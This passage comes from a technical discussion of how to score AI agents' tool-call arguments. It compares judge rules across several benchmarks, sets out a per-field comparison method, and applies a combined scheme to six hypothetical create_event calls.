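| Issue | Xu and colleagues | *VoiceAgentBench* | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the reference | The only standard | Guidance | The standard |
| Value missing from the call | Error | No rule | Usually an error |
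| Extra parameter | No stated rule | Passes if it is empty | Error |
| Number written as text | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| ID with different capital letters | No stated rule | No stated rule | Error |

The second row matters for candidate E, which leaves out the notes. The judge in *VoiceAgentBench* only has to check the values the agent supplied, and notes is optional, so E could pass both this judge and the schema check.

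One of the prompts by Zhu and colleagues, for searches in a database that finds texts by meaning, is lenient about some fields and strict about others. It accepts "places to eat in Paris, France" in place of "restaurants in Paris", but not "fruit apple" in place of "apple stock". Filters must match exactly, and if the user asked for the top five results, the call must request five.

Their other prompts are less consistent. With one, the judge ignores capitalization in tool names, while with another it has to check that capitalization matches, so a judge could pass a call in one category and fail the same call in another. The heading of a third prompt includes a "60% Pass Rate" standard, which a judge might take as a quota. In a web-browsing prompt, the judge has to look for an element's ID in the agent's log, which a line of code could do more reliably.

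On 300 runs from several benchmarks, three judge models had kappas of 0.91 to 0.95 with human labels, compared with 0.97 between two annotators. The judges' kappas are higher than the 0.80 in *VoiceAgentBench*, but many of the runs ended in a short answer that is easy to compare with a reference. These results don't show how well the judges check tool-call arguments.

Judges can also fail for technical reasons. Xu and colleagues retry up to five times if the judge returns an invalid reply. If it still gives no usable verdict, they count the request as a failure, so a fault in the judge lowers the agent's score. It would be fairer to leave such cases out and report how many there were.

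### Choosing a comparison for each field

The right comparison depends on what happens when a value is slightly wrong. The last column gives the role that a similarity score can have:

| Field | Comparison to use | Reason | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, such as email addresses and record IDs | Exact match; ignore case only if the service does | One wrong character can point to another person or record | Should not be used |
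| Numbers | Convert units, then compare; allow a tolerance only if the task does | A small change in the text can be a large change in the amount | Should not be used |
| Dates and times | Convert to the same form and time zone, then exact match; check that the tool can read the format | The next day looks almost the same but is wrong | Should not be used |
| Enumerated values, such as "low" or "high" | Exact match with the reference | The schema lists the only valid values, and opposites may have similar embeddings | Should not be used |
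| Lists | Match items in any order, or in sequence if the order matters | A score for the whole list can hide a missing item | Only for items that are free text |
| Search queries | Run both queries and compare the results; match filters exactly | Different wordings can find the same records | May decide if the search can't be run |
| Free text with little at stake, such as an event title | Text similarity with a tested threshold | Many wordings are acceptable and a poor one does little harm | May decide |
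| Free text that someone will act on, such as a message | A judge with the reference and the request | A single word can reverse an instruction | May only flag cases for review |
| Code, including database queries | Run it on test data and compare the results | Different code can do the same thing, and similar code can do something else | Should not be used |

Dates deserve particular attention because errors involving time were the most common type of parameter error for all five models Xu and colleagues tested, affecting 8.0% to 10.4% of the requests that needed a call.

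It is better to score code by running it than by exact match. On one set of database tasks, Zhu and colleagues tell the judge to require the same SQL statement as the reference, apart from small differences in case and spacing. An agent that lists two conditions in the opposite order would fail, even though its query returns the same rows.

### The six candidates under a combined scheme

These methods work best in sequence, with the cheap and reliable ones first. For create_event, a combined scheme could have four steps:

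1. Validate the call against the schema.
2. Convert the start time, duration and attendees to a standard form and require an exact match. Also fail the call if it leaves out a value that the reference contains.
3. Compare the title and notes with the reference. Identical text passes. The title also passes if its similarity is above a tested threshold, and the notes fail if their similarity is very low.
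4. Send all other notes to a judge, together with the reference and the user's request.

Every note that differs from the reference and isn't clearly unrelated to it should count as borderline and go to the judge, however high its score. Suppose the judge read only notes scoring between 0.70 and 0.90, with higher scores passing and lower ones failing. If the encoder gave candidate A's correct note 0.78 and candidate D's opposite instruction 0.93, the judge would read A's note, but D's would pass unread. These scores are assumed, but they follow the pattern that reversals have shown in tests.

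The next table compares this scheme with a single similarity score for the whole call and a threshold of 0.95. The whole-call scores are also assumed, based on A replacing most of a sentence while B and C change one character. The table also assumes that the calendar tool can read F's date format and that the judge is right about both notes.

| Candidate | What decides in the combined scheme | Combined verdict | Whole-call score (assumed) | Verdict at 0.95 |
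|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reworded notes | Judge | Pass | 0.94 | Fail, wrongly |
| B, one day late | Start time differs | Fail | 0.99 | Pass, wrongly |
| C, different address | Attendee differs | Fail | 0.98 | Pass, wrongly |
| D, opposite instruction | Judge | Fail | 0.98 | Pass, wrongly |
| E, notes omitted | Value missing | Fail | 0.93 | Fail |
| F, other date format | Start time matches after conversion | Pass | 0.96 | Pass |

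All six calls pass schema validation, and only A and D need the judge. The combined scheme gets all six verdicts right, while the whole-call score gets two right.

Changing the threshold would not fix the whole-call score. A scores below B, C and D, so any threshold that accepts A also accepts those three wrong calls. A threshold above 0.99 would give the most correct verdicts, four out of six, by rejecting every candidate. But it would also reject every reworded note from a good agent.

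The scheme takes more computation than a single similarity score, but less than sending every call to a judge. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calendar calls. If 150 fail one of the first two steps, 300 of the rest have notes identical to the reference and 50 have notes with a very low score, only the remaining 500 go to the judge. The counts from each step also show whether the agent mostly gets dates, addresses or messages wrong.

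The evaluator should have people label a sample of the judge's verdicts, as when testing a threshold. The evaluator should also read some of the 50 notes that failed without reaching the judge, because some could be correct but worded completely differently.
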